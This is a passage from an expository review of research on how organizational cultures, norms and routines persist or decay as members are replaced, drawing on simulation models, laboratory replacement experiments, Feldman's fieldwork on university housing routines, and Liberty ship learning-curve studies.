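- Departure. People with low scores are more likely to leave, because they dislike the place or because it dismisses them. Others leave for unrelated reasons, at a separate rate.

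Harrison and Carroll found that selective hiring and more intense socialization by management both raised the average score. The turnover rate hardly affected it.

In any period, turnover changes an organization's average score by the share of members replaced times the gap between the recruits' average score and the leavers'. If ten of a hundred members leave with an average score of 0.6 and ten recruits arrive with the same average, the organization's average doesn't change, even if the other ninety members average 0.9.

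A simplified calculation with invented rates shows what each mechanism contributes. Let a share *q* of members leave in each period. Those who stay close a share *s* of the distance between their score and a perfect 1, and recruits arrive with score *h*. If the leavers are typical members, the average settles at

[(1 − q)s + qh] / [1 − (1 − q)(1 − s)].

In the table, training closes 30 percent of the distance per period, and recruits score 0.6 if the organization selects them and 0.3 if it does not. In the last row, the members who leave also score 0.2 below the average member.

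| Mechanisms at work | Average score if 20% leave each period | Average score if 40% leave each period |
|---|---|---|
| Selective hiring only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Training only | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Selective hiring and training | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Selective hiring, training, and poor fits leave | 0.88 | 0.82 |

With selective hiring alone, turnover doesn't change average fit, which settles at the recruits' level. Training raises members above that level but takes time, so high turnover removes much of the gain. When the members who fit worst are the ones who leave, their departures also raise the average. In this example, doubling turnover lowers average fit by 0.06 with all three mechanisms, compared with 0.16 with training alone.

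The first row describes something close to the self-selection that worried Felin and Foss. Harrison and Carroll's model includes a parameter for selection but doesn't show what its value is in a real firm.

### Versions in which turnover strengthens a culture

Takahashi objected that the original model treated colleagues' influence as a uniform pull from the organization's average, when people are really influenced by the particular colleagues they meet. In the rebuilt version, simulated people move around and meet. Applicants meet recruiters three times before a hiring decision and pick up some of the culture on the way. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the probability that a member with score C leaves in a given period, retirement aside, is

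(1 − C)³ × AR + ER,

where AR sets how strongly poor fit drives people out and ER is the rate of leaving for other reasons. With AR at 0.5 and ER at 0.02, someone who scores 0.2 has a 28 percent chance of leaving, and someone who scores 0.9 has a 2 percent chance.

Turnover does matter in this version. Raising it from low to medium added about 3.5 points to the average on a 100-point scale after 100 steps, and raising it from medium to high added about 2 more. Members who fit badly left, and the recruits who replaced them had already learned something from the recruiters. Each increase in the growth rate lowered the average by about 2 points, though Takahashi concedes that this follows almost automatically from assuming that a growing firm is less choosy.

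Two other assumptions probably make turnover look less harmful than it is. First, when two members meet, the lower score moves toward the higher one and the higher score never falls, so a cynical recruit cannot discourage a veteran. Takahashi argues that such a meeting might equally motivate the veteran. Second, the hiring rule lowers the standard for recruits only when the firm is growing, so a firm of constant size can replace half its staff and still be as selective as before, which few personnel departments would find realistic.

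Harrison and Carroll's later work suggests something similar. Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* models a network in which everyone influences everyone else, and the influence between two people changes with how similar they are. As turnover rises, influence among people who joined at about the same time strengthens the network and makes the culture more stable. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021, first published in 2006), Harrison and Carroll applied their model to mergers, top management teams and terrorist organizations, and concluded that entry and exit are central to how a culture persists. One implication for mergers is that managers could unify the culture by making it clear to misfits that they do not belong, so that they leave. Carroll advised caution about this in his business school's publication (Stanford GSB, 2006), because it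 rests on "specific assumptions in a theoretical model".

### Accuracy, fidelity and what the models assume

March measures how well the organization's code matches the world, and Harrison and Carroll measure how well members match an ideal. Only Harrison and Carroll's measure resembles keeping a goal. A recruit can be right about whether customers will pay for next-day delivery when the organization is wrong. But a recruit who thinks a dictionary of Latin shouldn't cover Christian authors is disagreeing with the founders' plan, not correcting an error in it. If everyone in March's model agrees with the code and the code never changes again, the organization is in trouble as soon as the world changes, whereas an organization trying to keep its founders' goal would have completely succeeded.

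March's finding that newcomers improve the code doesn't carry over to goals. If the founders' aims replaced reality in his model, the code would learn from the members closest to those aims. This requires scoring each member against the aims, and once the founders have gone, nobody in the organization can do that with the same authority. Without reliable scores, a newcomer who departs from the code is as likely to corrupt the goal as to restore it.

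Both models also make optimistic assumptions about copying. In March's model, p1 determines how often a member learns an entry, and anyone who learns it copies exactly what the code holds, so two recruits with different backgrounds can't interpret the same rule differently. The code also needs no upkeep, whereas in Harrison and Carroll's model the culture decays unless people keep reinforcing it.

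The proportion of newcomers also matters. At the turnover rate March used for a changing world, about 45 members stay for every five who arrive. In Harrison and Carroll's original model, colleagues influence one another through their average score, which a few newcomers barely change. A large intake with low scores would lower the average that the next recruits learn from. If an organization replaced everyone at once, the recruits would have only their own average to learn from, plus any influence from management.

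The largest assumption in these models is that management's ideal stays the same. In Takahashi's version, training always pulls members toward a score of 1, and the meaning of that score never changes, as it might if a new chief executive arrived with a different ideal. The model can explain how an organization keeps its staff close to an ideal while they come and go, but not how the ideal itself survives. It also reduces a culture to one number, so a workforce that scores 0.9 might have kept the founders' purpose and dropped their dress code, or the other way round.

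## Laboratory groups whose members are replaced one by one

Experimenters can rule out self-selection more easily in a laboratory, because they can assign strangers to groups at random. In the *replacement method*, a small group does a task, the experimenter swaps one member for a newcomer, and the group does the task again. Each swap starts a new "generation", and a group of four needs four swaps to replace everybody.

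### A light in a dark room

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used this method to see how long a group would keep a belief that its members had no good reason to hold. Their task relied on an illusion in which a stationary point of light seems to move in a completely dark room. People asked how far it moved have nothing to measure against, so they listen to each other. Some members of the first generation were the experimenters' accomplices, who posed as ordinary subjects and said the light had moved 15 or 16 inches. Groups without accomplices settled on about 4 inches.

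Jacobs and Campbell's experiment had six conditions, according to *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976). Two were controls, one with a single naive subject and the other with three together. The other four started with groups of two to four people, including one to three plants. The experimenters then replaced the plants with naive subjects one at a time. Estimates fell sharply toward the natural level in all four of these conditions, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that the strongest ones might produce a tradition that lasted without weakening. The number of plants made little clear difference. Traces of the exaggeration remained for four or five generations after the last plant left, according to *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008),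 a review of such studies.

The exaggeration lasted four or five generations after the last planted member left. If the longest-serving member always leaves first, then for three of those generations a group of four still contains someone who heard a planted member. The exaggeration therefore outlasted the last direct witness by only one or two generations.

Jacobs and Campbell thought the tradition faded partly because each newcomer gave estimates slightly lower than the older members'. For example, a newcomer might hear estimates of 15 inches, see about 4, and compromise on 13. The next newcomer would hear some 13s among the 15s and compromise a little lower. Nobody decides to drop the tradition, and each person may feel they are going along with the group. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not preserve a belief against this steady correction, so beliefs that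 last must have some value of their own.

### How far-fetched a norm can be

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the estimates given by Jacobs and Campbell's plants had been too hard to believe. Estimates of the light's movement normally vary by several inches, so plants who always said 15 or 16 would have sounded odd as well as extreme. MacNeil and Sherif repeated the experiment with plants whose estimates varied over about 7 inches. The plants' estimates centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others, and a third set of groups had no plants. The subjects were male high school students who did not know each other. Each group had four members, who each called out 30 estimates per generation, and the plants were gone after three generations.

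The table shows the average estimate and the share of all estimates that fell within the plants' original range.

| Generation | 12-inch norm: average | Within range | 18-inch norm: average | Within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last with a plant | 11.8 in | 97% | 16.9 in | 79% |
| 1st without plants | 11.2 in | 91% | 15.9 in | 63% |
| 2nd | 10.6 in | 83% | 13.1 in | 28% |
| 4th | 9.9 in | 72% | 8.2 in | 5% |
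| 5th | 9.9 in | 65% | 7.6 in | 2% |
| 8th | 7.3 in | 27% | 6.5 in | 2% |

Groups that never had a plant averaged just under 5 inches. Each group's membership turned over completely between the first and fifth generations. Over that interval, the 12-inch groups kept about 80 percent of their exaggeration above the natural level, and the 18-inch groups kept about 26 percent.

From the fourth generation on, the groups that had started with the higher norm gave the lower estimates. Simple compromise cannot explain this, because if every newcomer had moved a fixed fraction of the way toward the natural estimate, the 18-inch groups would have fallen faster but stayed above the others. Subjects seem to have trusted their elders less when the elders' estimates were harder to believe. However, there were only two groups in each condition, and by the eighth generation the three conditions no longer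 differed reliably.

MacNeil and Sherif conclude that a norm survives for less time the more *arbitrary* it is, meaning the further it lies from what the present members would have settled on by themselves. They less convincingly attribute the faster collapse of Jacobs and Campbell's norm in 1961 to its narrow range. Both of MacNeil and Sherif's norms had the same wide range, so they never tested width separately, and their 18-inch norm still collapsed quickly. They also put the light twice as far from the subjects as Jacobs and Campbell had, so range was not the only difference between the studies.

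Their definition applies to real organizations too. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers at first had some success teaching the custom to conscripts, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still spoke this way. MacNeil and Sherif point out that civilians had no such custom, that enlisted men now had a better chance of becoming officers, and that there were very many newcomers. The last point fits Levitt and March's view that transmission tends to fail when many newcomers arrive at once.

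English spelling is at least as arbitrary as the norm in the dark room, and it has lasted for centuries. One likely reason is that schools keep teaching the spellings recorded in dictionaries, so children don't have to learn them from other people's approximations. The subjects in the dark room had no such record and heard only the current members' estimates, so each generation learned the norm from the previous generation's approximation of it. If somebody had posted the first group's estimates on the wall, the norm might have lasted longer, although subjects could still have disbelieved the estimates.

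The groups without planted members kept their norm for all eight generations. This is little evidence of transmission, because newcomers would probably have estimated about 5 inches whatever they heard from others. Selective hiring similarly makes a goal less arbitrary for the people who have to carry it on, because they are more likely to favor it already.

Arbitrary practices can also last when the alternatives are no better. Weick and Gilfillan (1971), whose experiment MacNeil and Sherif summarize, had groups of three play a game in which each player offered a number without conferring, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and taught each newcomer the group's procedure. Groups kept the easy procedures for all eleven generations, even though others were just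 as easy. Groups given complicated procedures had switched to easier ones by the fourth generation, even though every newcomer was taught the complicated one. They were still trying to hit the target, so they had changed their method but not their goal.

### Telling people that they belong to an organization

In 1977, the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated Jacobs and Campbell's experiment with instructions that emphasized membership of an institution or organization. Mesoudi and Whiten report that, with these instructions, later generations kept the arbitrary norm significantly more faithfully. They suggest that people conform more readily within a group they explicitly belong to.

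Zucker's later work suggests another explanation. According to Zucker (1987), theories of institutions agree that people treat an institutional practice as an external fact, much like a rule, and that the practice belongs to formal structures that do not depend on particular people or situations. On this view, a subject in the original experiment would take an answer of "15 inches" as the opinion of a stranger who could be mistaken. A subject given the organizational instructions would take it as the organization's established practice, so the departure of the person who gave the answer would matter less.

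If loyalty to the group explains the result, an organization should build team spirit, but if the rule's impersonal character explains it, the organization should attach its practices to jobs and procedures rather than to admired individuals. The instructions could have had both effects, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations. It does give some experimental support to Peter French's idea that corporate policy can survive a change of directors.

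### Traditions that pay

*Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004) reported on groups whose choices had consequences, unlike the subjects watching the light, who never found out that they were wrong. Groups of four students had to agree whether to solve an anagram on a red card or a blue one. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes. The length of the wait stayed the same throughout a session. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a newcomer joined, for 10 to 15 generations.

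An anagram took about a minute, so red earned each member roughly 10 cents a minute. Blue earned about 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute break, 8.3 with a two-minute break and 6.25 with a three-minute break. The experimenters ran six sessions with each length of break. With three-minute breaks, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With two-minute breaks, groups mostly chose red, though two later shifted far toward blue. With one-minute breaks, where blue was slightly better, groups preferred blue only weakly and often changed their minds.

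The traditions were therefore strongest where the payoffs differed most, which is also where newcomers could most easily have found the better choice without help. Mesoudi and Whiten warn that this experiment and several similar ones had no participants who worked on the task alone for the same length of time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement required a tradition.

The members did teach newcomers. Baum and colleagues had observers classify everything members said to influence a choice as accurate information, "mythology" (inaccurate information) or bare instruction. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, members steered newcomers to the better colour with both accurate and inaccurate claims about the payoffs. A group can thus pass on the right practice with the wrong reason for it, which works as long as conditions stay the same. If the experimenters had shortened the break halfway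 through, a newcomer who had learned a false reason for choosing red would have had trouble noticing that blue was now better.

Other groups have become more skilled while their members changed. Insko and colleagues (1983) set up "villages" of four people who made and traded paper models, and replaced one person in each village about every 20 minutes. Where trade was voluntary, productivity rose over the generations. Villagers passed on tactics such as giving a little more than they received, along with a rule that the longest-serving member took charge. That rule suits a group with constant turnover because there is always a longest-serving member. In other sessions, one village could confiscate the others' goods, which led to strikes, slowdowns, sabotage and lower earnings. The experimenters had assigned people to villages, so the conflict presumably came from the rules of trade rather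 than the villagers' personalities. For the same reason, a truce in Nelson and Winter's sense can outlast the people who made it.

March's simulations suggest that new members are useful because they bring different beliefs. But when Rose and Felton (1955) had groups discuss what they saw in ink blots, closed groups produced significantly more new interpretations than groups whose members were moved between them. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest that people who moved could repeat ideas they had already used elsewhere, while those who stayed had to think of new ones. March's recruits had random beliefs, so they could not run out of new ideas in this way. The experiment is a reason to doubt that turnover brings in new ideas regardless of where the new people come from. It does not refute March, because the interpretations had no right answers and the people who moved were not new recruits.

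### Messages from one generation to the next

In some experiments the generations never meet, and only information passes between them. Frederic Bartlett began this work in 1932 by having one person read a text and write it down from memory, then giving that version to a second person to do the same, and so on. The texts became much shorter and lost most of their details but kept the gist. English readers of Native American folk tales also left out supernatural events that made no sense to them, or replaced those events with familiar ones.

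A simple and familiar goal, such as "Write a complete dictionary of ancient Latin", could probably survive a long chain of retellings. A qualification such as "and treat graffiti as seriously as poetry" is more at risk, because it is a detail and many people would find it odd. Bartlett's subjects had to rely on memory, though, so the results apply better to what colleagues tell each other than to documents that anyone can reread.

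Schotter and Sopher (2003) ran a game in which two players each picked one of two options and earned money only if they picked the same one, but each player earned more from a different option. Some pairs saw what all the earlier pairs had chosen and earned, while others received advice from the previous pair about what to choose and why. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, advice produced conventions that lasted for long periods, with brief bursts of rapid change, whereas the record of past choices produced constant fluctuation. In this game almost any stable convention is better than none, so the experiment cannot show whether advice also preserves bad ones.

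### A card game as a miniature routine

Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan (1994) studied how a routine forms and where it is stored. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, they argue that members hold their parts of a routine in *procedural memory*, the memory for how to do things such as ride a bicycle. This memory works fairly automatically and is hard to put into words.

*Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1994) explains the game they devised, which uses the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each of the two players holds one card. Two more lie face down on the board and two lie face up, one of them on a spot called the target. On each turn, a player swaps their card for one on the board or passes. The hand ends when the two of hearts is on the target. One player may swap with the target only if the colours match, and the other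 only if the numbers match. The pair earns more by finishing quickly, and the players cannot talk.

If the four of clubs is on the target, the colour player can replace it with the two of clubs, which the number player then replaces with the two of hearts. Or the number player can put down the four of hearts, which the colour player then replaces with the two of hearts. The better strategy depends on the deal.

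Cohen and Bacdayan looked for reliability, speed, repeated sequences of moves and occasional use of a sequence where it was inefficient. Egidi and Narduzzo report in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts* that they found statistically significant evidence of all four. The typical pair used one favourite sequence in more than a quarter of its hands, and pairs that relied more on this sequence tended to need more moves overall.

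Egidi and Narduzzo think that repeated sequences of moves are an unreliable sign of a routine. Two players who follow the same rules will make different moves when the cards are dealt differently, so the two researchers looked for fixed rules of the form "if the board looks like this, do that". This matters for measuring fidelity because a successor who acts differently from a predecessor may be following the same rule in a new situation.

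They then tested whether early experience could make a pair stick to one strategy. For the first 15 hands, some pairs got deals that favoured one strategy and others got deals that favoured the other. Everyone then played the same 27 randomly dealt hands. Of about sixty pairs, 27 kept using almost only the strategy they had learned first, even on deals where the other was quicker. In an earlier replication by Egidi, in which 32 pairs played 40 hands without this training, most pairs had used both strategies in roughly the right proportions. Practice therefore does not have to produce a rigid routine, though it seems much more likely to when the early hands all favour one strategy.

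Habit may not be the only explanation for the rigidity. In some pairs, only one player discovered the second strategy, and the two coordinated badly. When players can't talk, a partner may misread a clever move, so someone who has found a better method may be unable to use it alone. Pairs that used both strategies well needed about six moves per hand, the same as pairs that stuck to one. Egidi and Narduzzo point out that a fixed strategy can be more efficient when a partner's moves are ambiguous, because it makes misunderstandings less likely.

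In preliminary tests, Egidi and Narduzzo asked players to explain their decisions, and the answers suggested that players were only partly aware of the rules they followed. This fits the claim about procedural memory and suggests that a departing player could not have written a complete handover note. But the experimenters never replaced a player, so the game provides evidence only about how members hold a routine, not about whether a newcomer would inherit it.

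*Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, by Wollersheim and Heimeriks, reports an experiment that came a little closer to turnover. In an extended version of the game, with 168 participants, pairs developed a routine and then had to swap roles without warning. Those in the condition meant to make them better at revising their routines used their resources more efficiently, chose more appropriate sequences and acted with more deliberation. Swapping roles resembles turnover in that each job gets a new occupant, but both occupants already know the game and each other.

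### Minutes instead of careers

Wollersheim and Heimeriks argue that researchers observing a real firm cannot see how its procedures would have developed under different conditions, whereas an experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest constant. This control makes Zucker's result informative despite its odd task. It also allowed MacNeil and Sherif to measure decay from one generation to the next, which is rarely possible in an organization where several things change every year.

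Their rates cannot be converted into years, though. A typical member of an anagram group belonged to it for 48 minutes and could not earn a promotion, a reputation or a pension. MacNeil and Sherif concede that their subjects had little personal involvement in the task, and note that political and religious attitudes can last for generations even when they no longer suit the circumstances. Laboratory norms may therefore fade unusually fast. But other conditions would have helped the norm survive: newcomers had no rival loyalties or ambitions, and each newcomer to a group of four met three people who already agreed.

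The experiments also provide little evidence about whether groups can pass on goals. The experimenters asked subjects in the dark room to judge the light accurately, and asked the card players to get the two of hearts onto the target. Each newcomer got the goal directly from the experimenters, who were never replaced, while older members passed on a belief or a method. To test whether a group can pass on a goal, experimenters would have to give it only to the first members, let newcomers learn of it only from existing members, and then see whether the group still pursued it after all the first members had left, even when this required sacrifices.

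## Field observation of how routines change while in use

Laboratory groups last a few hours at most, but colleagues in an office may perform the same routine together for years, and a researcher has to observe them for that long to learn what happens to it. Martha Feldman did this in the housing department of a large American state university, which housed about 10,000 single students and 4,000 family members. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) explains that she originally wanted to find out why routines stay the same, so she chose annual routines involving many people, which she expected to be the most stable. Over four years she spent about 1,750 hours watching the staff, talking to them and eventually working alongside them. Most of the routines changed substantially during that time.

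### The general idea and the performance

Feldman later developed a theory of such changes with Brian Pentland. In *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (2003), they distinguish two aspects of a routine. The *ostensive aspect* is the general idea people have of the routine, such as what staff in the housing department understood by "doing hiring". The *performative aspect* is particular people carrying out the routine at a particular time and place. They took the two terms from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who had used them to distinguish power in principle from power in practice.

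People use the general idea of a routine to guide what they do, but it never contains enough detail to simply carry out, so they have to fill in the rest each time. Each performance helps create, maintain and modify the idea that guides later performances.

This loop can change a routine even if the staff, the rules and the environment all stay the same. Suppose the same two people inspect the same student rooms with the same form every spring. The form asks for the condition of the furniture, and in the first year they write "good" or "damaged". A student disputes the charge for a scratched desk, so the next year they record every scratch. That takes so long that in the third year they examine the desks closely and only glance at the beds. Their idea of what inspecting a room involves has changed. An AI agent's goal can likewise drift while its instructions stay the same.

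The theory is less clear about whose idea of the routine counts. Grandinetti (2022), in *A Routine-Based Theory of Routine Replication*, objects that Feldman and Pentland treat the ostensive aspect both as the abstract idea of the routine and as the participants' various understandings of it, which may conflict. This makes fidelity harder to measure, because if a manager and a clerk have always understood a routine differently, a newcomer can be faithful to one understanding and not the other.

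### Changing the method to serve the goal

Feldman's 2000 paper describes a routine as a cycle in which people make plans, act on them, compare the outcomes with their ideals, and plan again. If the outcome is not what they intended, they may *repair* the routine, which can then become stable again. If the outcome creates a new opportunity, they may *expand* the routine to use it. If the routine works but still falls short of an ideal, they may *strive* to improve it. Expanding and striving can go on indefinitely, because each improvement may raise the standard for the next.

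The department's method of charging for damaged rooms is the simplest case. Staff often inspected rooms after the students had left and then sent the bill to the parents. The building directors, who usually ran one residence hall each, disliked this because parents paid too easily. A director often dealt only with the father's secretary, and the student never had to answer for the damage. The directors believed their job included teaching students to live away from their parents.

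One director devised a new procedure in which residents and staff filled in an inventory of the room together in the autumn and went over it again before the residents moved out. Other directors began copying it in the second year of the study, and all of them used it by the end of the fourth. The new procedure required more people and more scheduling, when everyone was busy with examinations. The old method would have been more efficient if the directors had only wanted to recover the money.

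Here the directors departed from their old behaviour because different actions served their goal better. A researcher who measured fidelity by comparing this year's actions with last year's would have recorded a loss of fidelity. However, the study does not establish where the goal came from. Feldman connects it with the norms of the director's job, which the directors may have learned in the department or brought from elsewhere.

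### One routine through several cycles

Every autumn, about 10,000 students moved into a dozen halls over three days. At first each hall made its own arrangements, which led to long traffic jams and angry parents. The bad feeling often lasted well after move-in and made it harder to build a community in the halls.

In the next cycle, a central administrator took over and arranged with the police to make the streets outside the halls one-way and partly close them. Families had thirty minutes to unload, with help from student volunteers, then moved their cars to car parks farther away. The actions had changed a great deal, but the goal was still to get everyone in with as little trouble as possible.

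The staff then turned to smaller obstacles. Traders selling carpet remnants in and around the lobbies had been blocking the entrances, so the department negotiated with them and gave them a separate site. This took more of the central staff's time than some of the earlier changes, and Feldman points out that it would have made no sense before those changes were made. She concludes that the outcome of the routine had changed the ideal. It would be more exact to say that the standard rose while the purpose stayed the same, but Feldman does not separate the two, because she uses "ideals" to cover values, goals, missions and expectations.

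In one year of Feldman's study, the athletic department scheduled the first home football game for the Saturday when students were due to arrive, without telling the housing staff. The city would not close streets for move-in on a game day, so the housing department moved the arrival dates earlier to get nearly everyone in before the weekend. It also organized activities to fill the days before classes. The staff were now maintaining a standard that had not existed a few years earlier, and they also had to keep thousands of students occupied.

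### When an efficient routine displaces a goal

The goal itself changed in the hiring routine. The department hired about 350 students a year as live-in hall staff. Applicants applied to each hall separately and could receive several offers or rejections. Almost everyone wanted a more efficient system, so a central administrator introduced one application, shared classes with scored group exercises, and a final meeting where the halls decided which one would make each applicant a single offer.

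The new staff were more uniformly capable, which divided people who had agreed on the reform. The central administrators saw a chance to train specialists in subjects such as eating disorders and alcohol abuse. The building directors wanted teams as varied as the residents. Before the reform, one hall had hired an applicant with a reputation for partying, partly because he would get on with residents the other staff could not reach.

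Feldman compares how staff dealt with two residents they thought had bulimia. In the first case, before the reform, the building director gave the whole staff information and support so they could help other affected residents. In the second, a staff member went to the hall's specialist, who consulted an outside expert and urged the resident to get medical care. The building director heard about the problem only at the end of the year, too late to help the neighbours, some of whom had become hostile. Neither approach had any visible effect on the resident concerned.

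A reform meant to save time weakened the aim of treating such problems as a matter for the whole hall, though nobody had decided to abandon that aim. The reform did not save the building directors any time, and some of them began to bypass the official process to get the teams they wanted. In Nelson and Winter's terms, the old arrangement may have worked as a truce, because the two groups did not have to discover that they wanted different things while each hall did its own hiring.

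### Documents and software

A manager who writes a routine down may not stop performances from changing it, because staff may interpret the written procedure in different ways, work around it or ignore it. *Designing routines* (Pentland and Feldman, 2008) uses a failed software implementation to warn against "the folly of designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action". An *artefact* here is anything people make for use in a routine, such as a form, a written procedure or a program.

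Luciana D'Adderio accepts that a procedure is not the routine, but thinks this view underestimates the influence of artefacts. In *Artifacts at the centre of routines* (2011), she argues that staff can always bypass a program in theory but seldom do in practice. They get used to its assumptions and stop noticing them. Colleagues may be unable to use work done outside the system, and managers can easily see who has not complied. Changing the program also takes time and programming skills that most staff lack.

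In *The performativity of routines*, D'Adderio (2008) takes her main example from her study of a car manufacturer's "engineering freeze", the point at which engineers stop freely altering a design so that production can go ahead. She describes a repeated cycle in which the formal procedure brings people's actions closer to it, the actions diverge from it, and then either the actions or the procedure change. The software classified a car as a hierarchy of parts and sub-parts, as design engineers did, whereas production engineers used logical statements about which parts go together. The design engineers' priorities therefore affected the work of people who did not share them.

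The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Pentland and Feldman argue that a designer cannot create a pattern of action by creating an artefact, while D'Adderio describes what happens once an artefact is part of many people's work. Each argument also draws on a case that favours it, since Pentland and Feldman discuss a failed implementation and D'Adderio discusses a system in use. Neither case shows how often procedures keep a routine stable.

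D'Adderio also writes that artefacts contain the intentions of the people who made and adapted them. This is true in a limited sense, since a program can make later staff act as its designers wanted, though the staff may never learn why. D'Adderio found that when a manufacturer transferred a production process to another site, the computer model still contained the first site's assumptions, and both the model and the local work changed as people used the model.

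### Can this account fit with routines as genes?

The theory of routines as genes requires routines to last long enough for competition to act on them, but Feldman watched them change from year to year. The two sides disagree partly about what a routine is. Hodgson and Knudsen mean a stored disposition, while Feldman and Pentland include the actions themselves. Grandinetti argues that the two views can be combined, because one side has concentrated on the knowledge behind the actions and the other on the actions. Nelson and Winter have also moved in this direction. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), written with two colleagues, they accept that routines are often "effortful accomplishments" and a source of change.

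Routines in the housing department were also more stable than the word "continuous" suggests. Throughout the study, the department took applications for staff jobs, screened and interviewed applicants, and sent offers or rejections. Geiger and Schroeder (2014) argue more generally that routines rest on stable organizational rules and are not always changing. But the stable steps in hiring were common to almost any employer. Selection would need to preserve the parts that changed, because they determined what kind of staff the department got.

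Feldman (2003), in *A performative perspective on stability and change in organizational routines*, proposes that a routine may stay the same because people think about what makes sense in their situation and reach the same answer again. Stability therefore does not prove that people are copying a routine automatically. In other cases habit is the better explanation. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, retells a story from the Cuban missile crisis about Soviet soldiers who landed in Havana in civilian clothes to avoid detection, then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away. The soldiers knew the goal, but a familiar situation set off the old routine. The housing staff had a year between performances to reconsider their routine, which probably made it easier to change.

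The two accounts can therefore share a definition of a routine and still differ on whether selection can work on it. The answer depends on whether the important parts of a routine change faster than competition can act on their results. Feldman's study cannot settle this, because it covers one department and at most a few performances of each routine.

Feldman's study also cannot show how common such change is. She notes that the staff were mostly professionals with discretion over their work, that their superiors supported change, and that parts of the organization were only loosely connected. She expects less change where people have little discretion. She also left the budgeting routine out of the paper because how it did and did not change was too complicated to describe briefly, so the published cases are not a fair sample even of the routines she followed.

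Causes are hard to establish for a similar reason. Feldman saw that directors disliked the damage bills and then adopted the inventory, but she had no comparable department where nobody proposed an inventory. She also did not separate the effects of experience from those of turnover, although the department hired hundreds of new student staff during the study. Even a long stay gives an incomplete record of what people did. Pentland (2016) recalls that his and Feldman's field notes contained only fragments of routines, and this frustration led him to develop ThreadNet, a program that finds patterns in records of action.

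## Production records and natural experiments on departing employees

Feldman watched one department for four years. Production records give much less detail about any single workplace, but they can cover thousands of workers month by month, listing hours worked, output, and sometimes who joined and who left. Economists use these records to estimate how much an organization has learned and how quickly it loses that knowledge. Because the records measure productivity, they provide direct evidence about know-how but only indirect evidence about goals.

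### The learning curve with forgetting

In many industries, the labour needed per unit falls as a producer makes more units. T. P. Wright described this pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936, and economists call it the *learning curve*. In the standard version, each doubling of a producer's total output to date cuts the hours per unit by the same percentage. Because that total can only grow, this version implies that a producer can never get worse at its work.

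Researchers who want to allow for forgetting replace total output with a stock of knowledge, K:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is output in period t, usually a month, and λ (lambda) is the share of the previous month's knowledge that the organization retains. If λ is 1, the organization loses no knowledge and K equals total output. If λ is 0.75, it loses a quarter of its stock every month, and after a year it has about 3 percent (0.75^12) of what it started with.

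| Monthly λ | Share left after a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 2.4 months |
| 0.96 | 61% | 17 months |
| 0.99 | 89% | 69 months |
| 1 | 100% | never |

Suppose a shipyard delivers ten ships a month, and each doubling of K cuts the hours per ship by 20 percent. With λ at 0.75, K stops growing at 40, because the yard then loses as much experience each month as it gains, ten ships' worth. If orders fall to five ships a month, K falls toward 20, and the hours per ship rise toward a level 25 percent higher than before. With λ at 1, K keeps growing through the slump, though more slowly, and the hours per ship keep falling.

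Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best fits the recorded hours, so much of their information comes from slumps and stoppages. The estimate reflects anything that makes past production count for less. From the equation alone, researchers cannot tell whether experienced workers left, stayed but lost some of their skill, or the yard switched to an unfamiliar ship.

### The Liberty ship dispute

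During the Second World War, American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. Economists have studied the yards repeatedly because many of them were building nearly the same ship at the same time. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used the yards' records in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990) and concluded that knowledge faded fast. They estimated that λ, the share of knowledge retained from one month to the next, was roughly 0.75.

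Wartime yards hired and lost a great many workers, but when Argote, Beckman and Epple added hiring and departures to their model, neither contributed significantly to changes in productivity, according to López and Suñé in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*. Argote and her colleagues presumed that the structure of the yards had protected them from the effects of turnover, as Sune and Fernandez (2009) report in *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*. It may have, but that doesn't explain why the yards forgot nearly everything within a year. Rusty skills don't explain it either, since people who build ships every day don't lose their skills that fast.

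The simplest explanation is that the yards forgot much less than the estimate implied, and later evidence supports this. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, compiled new data from primary sources at the US National Archives. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones, and Thompson concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". The data were detailed enough to control for changes in what the yards were building. This matters because a yard that switches to a less familiar vessel will need more hours per ship for a while, even if it has forgotten nothing.

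Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had already questioned how much of the productivity gain came from learning. The paper found that at Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme, much of the rise in output per worker went along with a rise in equipment per worker. Omitting equipment could also distort estimates of forgetting. When λ is low, K follows recent output closely. If new cranes arrive just as a yard expands, their effect on productivity can therefore look like new knowledge and push the estimate of λ down.

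Thompson's 2007 estimate deserves more weight than the 1990 one because it describes the same Liberty ship programme with better data. The 1990 result, which people cite as proof that organizations forget quickly, has not held up. More interestingly for the question of turnover, the 1990 paper also found that yards that began production later were more productive at the start than yards that had begun early. Workers at the later yards had not built the earlier ships, so some of the knowledge must have reached them in another form, unless those yards had better equipment.

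### Aircraft, pizzas and ambulances

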